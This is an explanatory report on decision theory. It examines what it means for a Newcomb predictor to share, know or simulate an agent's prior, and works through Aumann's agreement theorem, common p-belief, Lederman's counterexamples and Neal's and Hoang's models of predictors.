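# Common priors and predictors that model an agent's credences

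## What is assumed when a predictor shares or knows an agent's prior?

Some of the best-known problems in decision theory involve a predictor that forecasts an agent's choice and sets the payoffs before she chooses. Someone arguing about such a problem may assume that the predictor starts from the same probabilities as the agent, that it knows her probabilities and what she has learned, or that it knows how she uses both to choose. These assumptions are easy to confuse, but they support different conclusions.

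### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and she keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would take both. She knows all this and thinks the predictor is reliable.

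| | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states conditions that most discussions leave implicit. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. After the predictor has filled the boxes, the agent has ample time to think and may change her mind, but her thinking can no longer change what is in them. The predictor is right with the same probability, R, about people who take one box and people who take both. The agent cares only about the money from this one round.

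The argument for one-boxing treats her choice as evidence of what the predictor expected. The evidential expected value of an act is its expected payoff computed with probabilities conditional on her doing it. With R at 0.9:

- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

For any accuracy R, one-boxing is worth R × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. One-boxing is worth more when 2,000,000 × R exceeds 1,001,000, or R is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, but Neal thinks many people would still take only one.

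The argument for two-boxing is that taking the second box as well adds $1,000 whether or not the million is in the opaque box. Decision theorists call this dominance, meaning that one act does better than the other in every state of the world. Causal expected value also favors two-boxing. The calculation uses the agent's unconditional credence, p, that the million is there, because her choice cannot affect whether it is. One-boxing is then worth p × 1,000,000 and two-boxing p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever p is, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison.

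Dominance reasoning is not always reliable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he decides not to study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Two-boxers answer that their choice, unlike the student's, comes too late to affect what is in the opaque box. One-boxers point out that people who reason as they do end up richer, and causal theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, defend two-boxing without relying on dominance. They reject even the causal version of the principle and offer counterexamples to it.

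### Priors, evidence and common knowledge

The evidential calculation used a probability of 0.9 without specifying whose it was. Neal distinguishes the success rate that an outside observer would record from the agent's own probability, given everything she knows, that the predictor got her right. The calculation needs her probability, which can differ from the success rate. Neal's example is a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which the contestant faces a different problem from the original puzzle because she knows the predictor's evidence. A predictor with a 99% record asks her only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, so the 99% record gives her no reason to expect a million if she takes one box.

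A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A prior is the set of probabilities a party starts from before taking account of its evidence (or data), meaning what it has learned. Conditioning is the step from prior to current credence. For a hypothesis T and data D, it follows Bayes' rule: P(T given D) = P(D given T) × P(T) / P(D).

Suppose somebody draws one of four tickets, numbered 1 to 4. The agent's prior gives ticket 1 a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. Someone then tells her whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). If she hears "low", she rules out 3 and 4 and rescales the remaining probabilities, so her credence in ticket 1 rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

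Her information partition divides the possible states into cells, and she learns only which cell contains the actual state. Here the cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The predictor learns only whether the number is 1, is 4, or lies between them, so its partition is {1}, {2, 3} and {4}.

A proposition is common knowledge between two parties if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Suppose ticket 1 came up. The agent, having heard "low", knows that the ticket is not number 4, and so does the predictor. Each also knows that the other knows this. But the agent cannot exclude ticket 2. If it were ticket 2, the predictor would have heard "middle" and could not exclude ticket 3. If it were ticket 3, the agent would have heard "high" and could not exclude ticket 4. She therefore does not know that the predictor knows that she knows the ticket is not number 4, so the proposition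 is not common knowledge.

There is a quick test, due to the game theorist Robert Aumann and set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001). Start at the actual state, step to any state that lies in the same cell for either party, and keep stepping. A proposition is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state you can reach. From ticket 1 the agent's partition leads to 2, the predictor's leads on to 3, and the agent's leads on to 4. All four tickets are within reach, so nothing that rules out any of them is common knowledge. (The test takes for granted that both parties know how the partitions run, and know that they both know it.)

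### Sharing a prior, knowing a prior, knowing a rule

Two parties share a prior, or have a common prior, when they start from the same probabilities. Their credences can then differ only where their evidence does. Sharing a prior does not give either party access to the other's credences. Suppose the predictor and the agent share a prior over the tickets, the predictor knows this, and ticket 2 comes up. The predictor hears "middle", but the agent may have heard "low" or "high". The predictor would need her evidence to work out whether her credence in ticket 1 is two thirds or zero.

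A predictor can also know an agent's prior without sharing it. Suppose the predictor thinks the draw is fair and assigns each ticket a probability of one quarter, but knows the agent's lopsided prior and hears exactly what she hears. When they hear "low", the predictor's own credence in ticket 1 is one half, and it correctly computes that hers is two thirds.

The same gap arises when the uncertainty is about what the agent will do. The predictor's forecast, written as ω in later formulas, is its own credence that she will take one box, while her act credence is the probability that she herself gives to taking one box. A predictor may act on either, and Hoang (2020) studies a case of each in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb’s paradox*. In his treatment of Newcomb's problem, the agent believes that the predictor has her prior, all her data and possibly more, and that it fills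 the box according to its forecast. This report calls such a predictor a better-informed forecaster. Elsewhere in the paper, she is convinced that the predictor has her data and knows her prior, so that it can compute her act credences and set the rewards based on them. This is a credence-reading predictor, which can compute her credences without sharing any of them.

In both cases, the assumption concerns what the agent believes about the predictor. The predictor's actual abilities determine what is in the box, but the agent's expected values depend on the abilities she believes it has. If she wrongly believes the predictor is a better-informed forecaster, she will calculate those values just as she would if she were right.

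Her credences still do not settle her choice. Hoang divides the agent into an epistemic system, which forms credences, and a decision system, which picks the act, and he lets the epistemic system be unsure what the decision system will do. Two agents could share the same prior, evidence and credences, with each unsure what she will do and each putting the predictor's accuracy at 0.9. If one agent's decision system maximises evidential expected value and the other's maximises causal expected value, the first takes only the opaque box and the second takes both. A predictor that knew only their credences could not tell which agent would make which choice.

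A simulating predictor predicts an agent's choice by running her decision rule, so it needs to know the rule and whatever inputs the rule uses. Hoang recovers the classic, all-knowing predictor this way. How much the predictor has to know about her credences depends on the rule. If she maximises causal expected value, her prior is irrelevant because she takes both boxes however likely she thinks the million is. The predictor needs to know only her rule and that she understands the set-up. If she maximises evidential expected value, the predictor must also find out whether she puts its accuracy above or below 0.5005.

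A predictor can do fairly well without any of this. Neal describes one that sorts people into categories by background and looks up how often earlier members of each category took one box. It doesn't need to share anyone's prior or know anyone's reasoning. If the agent has no idea which choice is more common in her category, and no reason to think she is unusual within it, the same evidential calculation can still apply. So Newcomb's problem as such requires no common prior, though particular arguments about it may.

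### Where the common prior comes from

The common prior comes from game theory, where it addressed a different problem. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) wanted to analyse games whose players do not know one another's payoffs, such as two firms competing on price when neither knows the other's costs. The price the first firm should charge depends on its beliefs about the second firm's costs. It also depends on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's beliefs, and so on. Describing these beliefs directly requires an endless stack of probability distributions over probability distributions for each player.

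Harsanyi replaced the stack of beliefs about beliefs with a single basic probability distribution that every player knows. Before play begins, chance draws a "type" for each player from this distribution. A type is a full description of a player's payoffs and information. Each player sees only his own type and conditions on it. Suppose two firms each have low or high costs, and the basic distribution gives 0.4 to both low, 0.4 to both high and 0.1 to each mixed case. A firm that finds its own costs low gives its rival a 0.4/0.5, or 80%, chance of low costs too. A low-cost rival would give the firm an 80% chance of low costs, and a high-cost rival would give it 20%, so the firm's expectation of its rival's credence is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The firm can calculate every higher level of belief from the same four probabilities in the same way, which ends the regress.

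Modeling players with a common prior assumes what Harsanyi called consistency, which means that their beliefs could all have come from conditioning a single distribution. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), he showed that such a distribution is essentially unique if it exists, and he recommended using a consistent model unless there are special reasons not to. He also extended the theory to inconsistent games. Researchers have since disputed whether rational people must start from the same prior.

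Harsanyi's players share a prior and know that they share it. They do not know one another's types, so each lacks the others' evidence. The theory also gives everyone the same decision rule, which is to maximise one's own expected payoff. Someone who applies the term "common prior" to Newcomb's problem can bring in these other assumptions without noticing, or can change some of them without saying so, for instance by letting the predictor see the agent's evidence as well. We should therefore ask whether each argument about prediction requires a predictor that shares the agent's prior, one that knows her prior and evidence, or one that knows the rule by which she decides.

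## What follows when two parties share a prior and know each other's data?

Two parties who start from the same prior P and condition on exactly the same data D end up with the same credence, P(A given D), in every proposition A. This includes the proposition that the agent will take only the opaque box. The predictor's credence in that proposition is the forecast, ω, and the agent's is her act credence, so the two must be equal. If she is 70% confident that she will take only the opaque box, the forecast is also 70%.

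Two parties who share a prior and know each other's data can reach the same credences by conditioning that prior on both sets of data. In the four-ticket example, the shared prior is 0.4 for ticket 1 and 0.2 for each of the others. Suppose ticket 2 comes up, and the agent hears "low" while the predictor hears "middle". Once they tell each other, both are certain of ticket 2. The exchange has to go both ways. If the predictor learns that the agent heard "low" but she doesn't learn what it heard, it is certain of ticket 2 while her credence in ticket 2 stays at 0.2/0.6, or one third.

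In most prediction problems, the agent does not know what the predictor saw when it examined her. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that, under some conditions, their credences must still match.

### Aumann's theorem

According to the theorem, if two people have the same prior and their credences in some proposition are common knowledge, those credences are equal. Neither person has to know any of the other's data, and their data may be quite different.

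The proof uses the stepping test for common knowledge. Let M be the set of all states you can reach from the actual one, A the proposition, a the agent's credence in A, and ω the predictor's credence in A.

1. M consists of whole cells of the agent's partition, because anyone who reaches one state in a cell can step to the others. It also consists of whole cells of the predictor's partition.
2. The agent's credence is common knowledge, so it equals a in every state in M. It is therefore a in each of her cells within M.
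3. For each of those cells, C, this means that P(A and C) = a × P(C). Adding up over the cells gives P(A and M) = a × P(M), so a = P(A given M).
4. The same sum over the predictor's cells gives ω = P(A given M). Both parties have the same P and the same M, so a = ω.

In one example, the agent knows her mood and the predictor has a file on her past choices, but neither is enough to determine what she will do.

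| State | Prior | What she takes | Her cell | The predictor's cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | one box | {1, 2} | {1, 3} |
| 2 | 0.1 | both | {1, 2} | {2, 4} |
| 3 | 0.1 | both | {3, 4} | {1, 3} |
| 4 | 0.4 | one box | {3, 4} | {2, 4} |

Her credence that she will take one box is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 whichever cell she is in, and the predictor's is also 0.8 in either of its cells. All four states are reachable from one another, so M is the whole table, and the prior probability of one-boxing is 0.8. Both credences are common knowledge and they match, as the theorem requires.

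But suppose the actual state is 1. She has narrowed it down to {1, 2} and the predictor to {1, 3}, so pooling their data would make them certain that she will take one box. The theorem guarantees that their credences are equal, but these can differ from the credences they would have if they shared everything they know.

It is also not enough for each party to know the other's credence. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, which we can read as a case where the agent takes one box in states 1 and 4. She can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the predictor can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. In state 1, her credence that she will take one box is 1/2, and the predictor's forecast is 1/3. She knows the forecast because it is 1/3 in both states she considers possible, and the predictor knows her credence because it is 1/2 in every state. They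 still disagree because the forecast is not common knowledge. The predictor cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 she could not rule out state 4, where the forecast would be 1.

Suppose they now announce their credences in turn. She says 1/2, and the predictor learns nothing from this. The predictor says 1/3, which publicly rules out state 4. She says 1/2 again. In state 3 she would now know that she was going to take both boxes and would have said 0, so the predictor rules out state 3 and raises its credence to 1/2, and they agree.

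Aumann illustrates this process with a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Two people each toss it once in private, and one sees heads and the other tails. Their credences in heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. If each knows that the other made a single toss, one exchange of credences reveals both results and they settle on 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other tossed, a credence of 1/3 could come from one toss or from four, and they may need several exchanges. Aumann's result implies that they keep revising until their credences are equal.

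### A forecast of the agent's own act

The proof does not restrict what A can be about, so A can be the agent's own choice. If the forecast and her act credence are both common knowledge, they are equal. An agent who faces a publicly known forecast of 0.99 that she will take one box is 99% sure that she will, and if the forecast is 1, she is certain.

When the forecast ω is 1, the agent only needs to know its value, which does not have to be common knowledge. If she knows it, the predictor is certain of one-boxing in every state she considers possible. A predictor that conditions on true data cannot be certain of something false, except in states with zero prior probability. So, apart from those exceptions, she takes one box in every state she considers possible, and her own credence in one-boxing is 1.

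A forecast strictly between 0 and 1 constrains the agent's credence less than a forecast of 0 or 1 does. Suppose she has already decided, while the predictor knows only that half the people like her take one box. The forecast of 0.5 can be common knowledge even though her credence that she will take one box is either 1 or 0, because that credence is not common knowledge. The proof then shows only that her possible credences, weighted by the prior, average 0.5.

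The theorem may seem to raise a difficulty for Newcomb's problem. A perfect predictor's forecast is always 0 or 1, and the agent knows that. If she shares its prior, the theorem appears to make her certain of her choice before she has made it. She would then have nothing to deliberate about. The evidential calculation would also require a probability conditional on an act to which she assigns probability 0, and the usual definition leaves such probabilities undefined.

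The mistake is to confuse common knowledge that the forecast is 0 or 1 with common knowledge of which value it is. An example with two states is enough to show the difference.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| What she takes | one box | both |
| In the opaque box | $1,000,000 | nothing |
| Forecast, ω | 1 | 0 |
| Her act credence | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The predictor's partition has cells {1} and {2}, so it always knows which state is actual. The agent's has the single cell {1, 2}. They share a prior, the predictor is never wrong, and all of this is common knowledge. Suppose state 1 is actual. The forecast is 1 and her act credence is 0.6, but she cannot rule out state 2, where the forecast is 0, so the value of the forecast is not common knowledge. The theorem therefore does not apply.

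It is even common knowledge here that the two credences differ, since hers is 0.6 and the predictor's is either 1 or 0. But she cannot know whether the predictor's is higher or lower than hers. Her credence is the average of the forecasts she considers possible, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, so it cannot be below all of them or above all of them.

The agent loses her uncertainty about her choice if she learns the forecast. If someone opened the opaque box and showed her the million before she chose, only state 1 would remain and she would be certain of taking one box. In the standard problem, the box stays closed while she chooses.

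In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet ask when two parties could have a common prior under which it is common knowledge that their credences in a proposition coincide. Setting aside cases of certainty, this is possible exactly when there is a finite set of states in which it is common knowledge that neither party can tell whether the proposition is true, and this remains so if the set itself becomes common knowledge. A predictor that always foresees an agent's act can tell whether she will do it, so no prior could make it common knowledge that the predictor's forecast matches her credence while she is still unsure what she will do.

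### When common knowledge is only approximate

Common knowledge is a demanding condition, but we can weaken it by replacing knowledge with high credence. A party *p-believes* a proposition if its credence in it is at least p. An event is *evident p-belief* if both parties p-believe it whenever it happens. A proposition is *common p-belief* if some evident p-belief event has happened and both parties p-believe the proposition in every state in that event. When p = 1, this amounts to common knowledge, apart from states of zero probability.

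Neeman proved in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996) that if two parties with a common prior have common p-belief of their credences in A, those credences differ by at most 1 − p. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet had introduced common p-belief in 1989 and obtained a limit of 2(1 − p). At p = 0.95, Neeman's limit is 0.05 and theirs is 0.10. Their limit is uninformative when p is one half or less, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

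The proof adapts Aumann's. It considers the set of states in which the agent p-believes the evident event from the definition, and the set in which the predictor does. Each set consists of whole cells for the party in question, so the same adding-up shows that the agent's credence is the probability of A given her set, and the forecast is the probability of A given the predictor's set. The two sets need not be identical, as they were in Aumann's proof, but given either one, the other has a probability of at least p. If x is the probability of A within their overlap, the credence and the forecast must each lie between p × x and p × x + (1 − p), because the part of each set outside the overlap makes up at most 1 − p of that set's probability and could lie wholly inside A or wholly outside it. The credence and the forecast therefore differ by at most 1 − p.

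The two-state version of Newcomb's problem reaches this limit. When state 1 is actual, the predictor is certain of it and the agent gives it credence 0.6. It is then common 0.6-belief that the forecast is 1 and her act credence is 0.6, a gap of 0.4. If the prior for state 1 were 0.99, the gap would be 0.01.

Neeman shows that the limit cannot be improved, using an example in which each party is unsure of the other's credence. With p at 0.9, three states have prior probabilities of 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. If the example is read as a prediction problem, the agent takes one box in states 1 and 2 and both boxes in state 3. The predictor knows only which choice she will make, and she knows only whether the state is 1. In state 2, the forecast that she will take one box is 1, and her act credence is 0.9. She cannot rule out state 3, where the forecast would be 0, and the predictor cannot rule out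 state 1, where she would be certain of her choice.

Two parties who have a little doubt about each other's credences can disagree, but only a little. Suppose an agent and the predictor have common 0.99-belief that the forecast is 1. The agent must then be at least 99% sure that she will take one box, but she need not be certain. If she isn't certain, her probabilities conditional on taking both boxes are still defined.

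Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, examine how much of this depends on probabilities by replacing them with plausibility values, which need not be numbers or all be comparable with one another. They show that, given a suitable way of adding these values, the agreement result is equivalent to a fact about overlapping events: if two events are each highly plausible given the other, then conditioning on one rather than the other makes little difference to the plausibility of anything else. They prove one version of the theorem that also uses a kind of multiplication, and another that replaces multiplication with two conditions on how plausibilities compare. Their results cover conditional probability structures, which allow conditioning on events of probability zero, so the limit on disagreement does not depend on the usual definition of conditional probability.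 The theorem typically fails or becomes trivial for models of belief that do not meet the conditions.

### Must the shared prior itself be common knowledge?

People who respect each other's opinions often disagree in public and go on disagreeing. Aumann thought this might be evidence against common priors, though not conclusive, since each person may suspect the other of systematic errors. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, offers another way to keep the common prior. He points out that Aumann's proof assumes more than the theorem states. It applies a single P in every state in M, including states that both parties can rule out, so it makes their shared prior common knowledge. The usual argument for a common prior, that rational people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs, supports the claim that they share a prior but not that they know they do.

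His example has six states and two people, Evens and Odds. Evens learns which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the actual state. Odds learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. Evens always has a prior of 1/6 for each state. Odds has the same prior in states 1 to 3, but in states 4 to 6 his prior is 4/9 for state 5 and 1/9 for each of the other five. The proposition is that the state's number is even.

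Evens has a credence of 1/2 in every state. Odds has a credence of 1/3 in states 1 to 3, where one of three equally likely states is even. In states 4 to 6 his credence is (1/9 + 1/9)/(6/9), which is also 1/3. Both credences are therefore common knowledge. In state 1, the two people have the same prior, both know that they do, and both condition correctly, yet they openly disagree. They can disagree because Odds does not know that Evens knows that they share a prior. Odds cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 Evens could not rule out state 4, where their priors differ.

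If Odds also has the uniform prior in states 4 to 6, his credence there becomes 2/3, because two of the three states are even. His credence is then 1/3 in some states and 2/3 in others, and Evens's cell {3, 4} contains one state of each kind, so Odds's credence is no longer common knowledge. The disagreement therefore depends on the unusual prior, which Lederman chose so that Odds's credence is the same in every state. The 0.8 in the earlier table needed careful arithmetic too, so this tuning is not a special weakness of the example. Aumann's theorem holds if one prior applies in every state, but Lederman has shown that it fails if "the same priors" means only that the two people actually have the same prior.

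Lederman argues that requiring common knowledge that the priors match is still too weak, because people might know that they share a prior without knowing which one it is. In an example from his thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, Leo and Ulrich have the same prior as each other in all seven states, but the prior they share in states 1 to 4 differs from the one they share in states 5 to 7. It is common knowledge that they share a prior, and also that Leo's credence in a certain proposition is 2/3 and Ulrich's is 1/2.

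This example needs a stronger assumption than the first, because in some states Ulrich does not know which prior he himself is using. Some ignorance of this kind is unavoidable. If both people always knew their own priors, the shared prior could not change within any cell, so it could not change anywhere in M, and it would be common knowledge which prior it was. Lederman thinks such ignorance is common and gives himself as an example, since he has no belief about whether the prior gives less than one half to space-time being supersymmetric. That is believable of people, but harder to accept for an agent who calculates expected values from her own credences. Ulrich's credence in state 4 is 1/16 if he is in state 3 and 3/10 if he is in state 5, so if he could tell what his credences were, he could tell those states apart.

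The theorem also needs common knowledge that both parties condition correctly. In another example from *Uncommon Knowledge*, Arnheim and Diotima commonly know that they have a uniform prior over six states. Arnheim learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and Diotima whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. The proposition is that the state is 1 or 6. Arnheim's credence is always 1/3. Diotima's is 1/2 in states 1 and 2, and in the others it ought to be 1/4, but there she updates badly and arrives at 1/2 again. In state 1 both have conditioned correctly, and they still disagree as a matter of common knowledge, because Arnheim cannot rule out a state in which she would have made a mistake. (Lederman finds similar exceptions when people can know something without knowing that they know it, or can update on falsehoods.)

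An argument that uses Aumann's theorem to equate the forecast with the agent's act credence therefore requires the agent and the predictor to share a prior and to have common knowledge of that prior, of the fact that both condition on it, and of both credences. These conditions matter much less when the forecast is 1. If the agent knows that the forecast is 1, and the predictor has updated only on truths and gives positive probability to every state it has not ruled out, then she takes one box in every state she considers possible. Her own credence is then 1, even if she and the predictor started from different priors.

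## How can a predictor who knows the agent's prior and evidence be modelled?

Aumann's theorem compares the predictor's forecast with the agent's credence, regardless of how the predictor arrived at the forecast. A better-informed forecaster, a predictor that reads the agent's credence and a predictor that simulates the agent can each give a different output in the same situation.

Suppose the agent's evidence leaves four states open. These states differ in details of her decision system that she cannot observe, so she takes one box in some of them and both boxes in others. The last three columns give the output of each kind of predictor.

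| State | Her credence in the state | What she takes | Better-informed forecaster | Credence-reading predictor | Simulating predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | one box | 0.8 | 0.6 | one box |
| 2 | 0.1 | both | 0.8 | 0.6 | both |
| 3 | 0.2 | one box | 0.4 | 0.6 | one box |
| 4 | 0.3 | both | 0.4 | 0.6 | both |

### The better-informed forecaster

This predictor has all the agent's data and more, so its partition is finer than hers, with each of its cells lying inside one of hers. In the table, it can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}, but she cannot. Its probability that she will take one box is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in {1, 2} and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in {3, 4}.

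Hoang proves that an agent who learned such a forecast would adopt it as her own credence. He calls this the argument of authority. The proof in terms of partitions is as follows, where C is the agent's cell and A is the proposition that she takes one box.

1. The predictor's cells divide C into smaller cells. In each smaller cell, B, the forecast is P(A given B).
2. Suppose the agent learns that the forecast is x and learns nothing else. She keeps every smaller cell in which the forecast is x and discards the rest. Let U be the set of states she keeps.
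3. In each cell she keeps, P(A and B) = x × P(B). Adding up over these cells gives P(A and U) = x × P(U), so P(A given U) = x.

Before she learns the forecast, her act credence must be the average of the forecasts she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. This average is the forecast's expected value, E[ω]. In the table, she gives each pair of states a probability of 0.5, so E[ω] = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which equals her act credence.

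The proof adds up probabilities in the same way as Aumann's, but it requires the predictor to have all the agent's data and doesn't require common knowledge of anyone's credence. In Aumann's four-state example, the agent knew that the forecast was 1/3 but was right to keep her credence of 1/2, because she had ruled out a state that the predictor had not. The proof also requires a shared prior, since otherwise the x in step 3 would be the predictor's probability, not the agent's.

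The result concerns her credence conditional on the forecast. It does not cover telling her the forecast, which might change what she does. A contrary person who hears that she will probably take one box might take both. The four states in the table describe what she does when nobody tells her the forecast, so we cannot infer from them what she would do if she were told.

A better-informed forecaster can be well calibrated and still be wrong about what she will do. When it forecasts a probability of 0.8 that she will take only the opaque box, she takes both boxes one time in five. The rule for filling the opaque box also affects how often its contents match her choice. Hoang's predictor tosses a biased coin that puts the million in the box with probability ω. Under this rule, the contents match her choice 60% of the time in the table. If the predictor instead filled the box whenever ω was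 at least one half, they would match 70% of the time.

Hoang argues that someone could predict a person better than she can predict herself, because people know little about how their own decision systems work. Large institutions likewise hire outside auditors to find out how their own decisions were made. A philosopher who had put Newcomb's problem to generations of students might predict the next student's answer better than the student could. Hoang's threshold theorem, covered in the next section, concerns how much more the predictor must know before one-boxing has the higher evidential value.

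### The credence-reading predictor

This predictor applies Bayes' rule to the agent's prior and evidence to compute her act credence. In the table, it computes 0.6 in every state, which is always exactly right. But it cannot tell which act she will choose. If it predicted the act she thinks more likely, it would always predict one-boxing and would be wrong in states 2 and 4, which have a total probability of 0.4.

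The credence-reading predictor's output also gives the agent no new information, because she could have done the same calculation. Learning it would leave her credence at 0.6, whereas learning the better-informed forecast would move it to 0.8 or 0.4.

(A better-informed forecaster can usually read her credences too. Its cells lie inside hers, so if it knows how her partition runs, it knows which of her cells is actual. It then has both her 0.6 and its own 0.8 or 0.4.)

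A predictor who knows the agent's prior and evidence can still be wrong about her credences in two ways. First, the predictor calculates her credences by conditioning her prior on her evidence, so if she conditions badly, the result is the credences she ought to have rather than the ones she has. Second, her evidence may have changed since the predictor examined her. Neal counts the state of her deliberation as part of what she knows, so she gains evidence if she notices halfway through that she is leaning towards taking one box.

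A predictor like this can still cause the agent trouble without knowing what she will do, because it can make the rewards depend on her credences. For example, the predictor in Hoang's impossibility theorem puts the prize in a box that she thinks she is unlikely to choose.

### The simulating predictor

The simulating predictor runs the agent's decision rule and gets an act, or a probability if the rule involves real chance. It predicts correctly in all four states of the table because it has access to the details of her decision system that distinguish them. It fails if it has the wrong rule or misses an input, or if she changes after it examines her. Hoang applies this last point to the agent herself, who may know exactly what her decision system was like a few seconds ago and still be unsure what it will do when it runs.

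An agent is easy to simulate if it is certain to follow a simple rule, such as maximising causal expected value. Most people don't follow a fixed rule. They think the problem over, remember an argument and change their minds, sometimes more than once, and a predictor would have to reproduce all of that to be sure of getting the same answer.

### Predicting from a person's category

According to Neal, the kind of predictor someone could actually build today looks up the past choices of people in the same category as the agent.

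A predictor that went with the more common choice in each category would usually be more accurate about one group of choosers than the other. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. This predictor would be right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To make the two rates equal, it has to randomise. If it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for a random 13.9% of the first, it is right about 77.0% of one-boxers and 77.0% of two-boxers, the highest equal accuracy these categories allow. In another of Neal's examples, with three categories, the highest equal accuracy is 70.7%. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, but all are far above the 50.05% at which evidential and causal expected value start to favour different choices.

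A third example, in which the predictor is 94.1% accurate, shows why a predictor's accuracy should not be confused with its forecast. In this example, 10% of people belong to a category in which 40% take one box, and nobody outside the category does. The predictor predicts one-boxing for 94.1% of the people in the category and for nobody else. It therefore predicts correctly for 94.1% of one-boxers and 94.1% of two-boxers. Yet its credence that any given member of the category will take one box is only 0.4, and most of its one-box predictions are wrong. An agent who knew her category and deferred to the predictor would have a credence of 0.4 that she will take one box.

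The predictor would have to deceive people to collect its data. People may not act as they say they would in a hypothetical case, so the predictor would have to convince a large sample that they were facing the real problem before it could predict anyone's choice. Neal suggests bribing people to pose as past participants and vouch for the predictor's accuracy. The predictor would then adjust the accuracy it claimed until it matched what it could achieve. With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are more than a million categories, too many to sample one by one, but a statistical model based only on pairs of attributes would need just 231 parameters.

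The nearest thing to a trial is a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which Neal reviews. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in a series of two-player games. They also said that 92% of those who had taken only the opaque box had found the prize in it, against 17% of those who had taken both. Of the 40, 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks this probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

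Neal argues that it is rational to take both boxes when the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's category. The agent's choice and the prediction are correlated because they have common causes, such as schooling, family, or books that many people in her category have read. She doesn't know which causes matter, but whichever they are, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more. Neal draws on a story by John Pollock in which a single gene disposes people to take one box or two, and the predictor looks at the gene. Pollock says that someone who had tested herself for the gene should take both boxes, whichever variant she had. Neal concludes that she should also take both without the test. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, disagrees. In his view, she faces a different problem after the test, because her choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, and assuming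 that this makes no difference would amount to assuming that evidential decision theory is wrong.

### Simulating a person's thoughts

More categories would improve the predictions, but Neal argues that they cannot bring the accuracy close to 1. Some people's choices depend on whether a certain memory surfaces, or on whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. He thinks that to predict such people with 99.99% accuracy, a predictor would have to measure a participant's brain in detail and simulate her thoughts and surroundings before she starts to deliberate.

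This is far beyond present technology, and it may not be possible at all. In a world of classical physics it could be done in principle, but quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to copy an unknown physical state exactly. What matters then is whether thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, and nobody knows. Neal's guess is that one could create a conscious being very similar to the participant, but that for some people this being would quite often choose differently. (An exact copy would be easy to make if the participant were a program on a digital computer, but he treats that as a different problem.)

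His claim applies to a population that includes people whose thinking is hard to predict. If everyone followed a firm and known rule, a predictor could be almost perfect by looking up the rule, without simulating anyone's thoughts. So near-perfect accuracy does not by itself show that the predictor ran a simulation. To infer that, the agent must also believe that people like her are too changeable to predict any other way.

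Neal assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious and has the same thoughts as she does. If the predictor uses such a simulation, someone deliberating about the boxes cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. If she is the real participant, taking both boxes gains her an extra $1,000. If she is the simulation, her choice determines what goes into the real opaque box, and taking only that box gains the real participant $1,000,000. Neither act is better in every state, so the dominance argument for two-boxing no longer applies.

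Neal gives each possibility a credence of one half. The causal expected value of one-boxing then exceeds that of two-boxing by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, however accurate the predictor is. The evidential expected value of one-boxing is also higher, by $999,000 times the accuracy. Neal infers that the strong intuition for one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor does not support evidential decision theory, because one-boxing is also the better choice under causal decision theory in the only case where such a predictor is possible.

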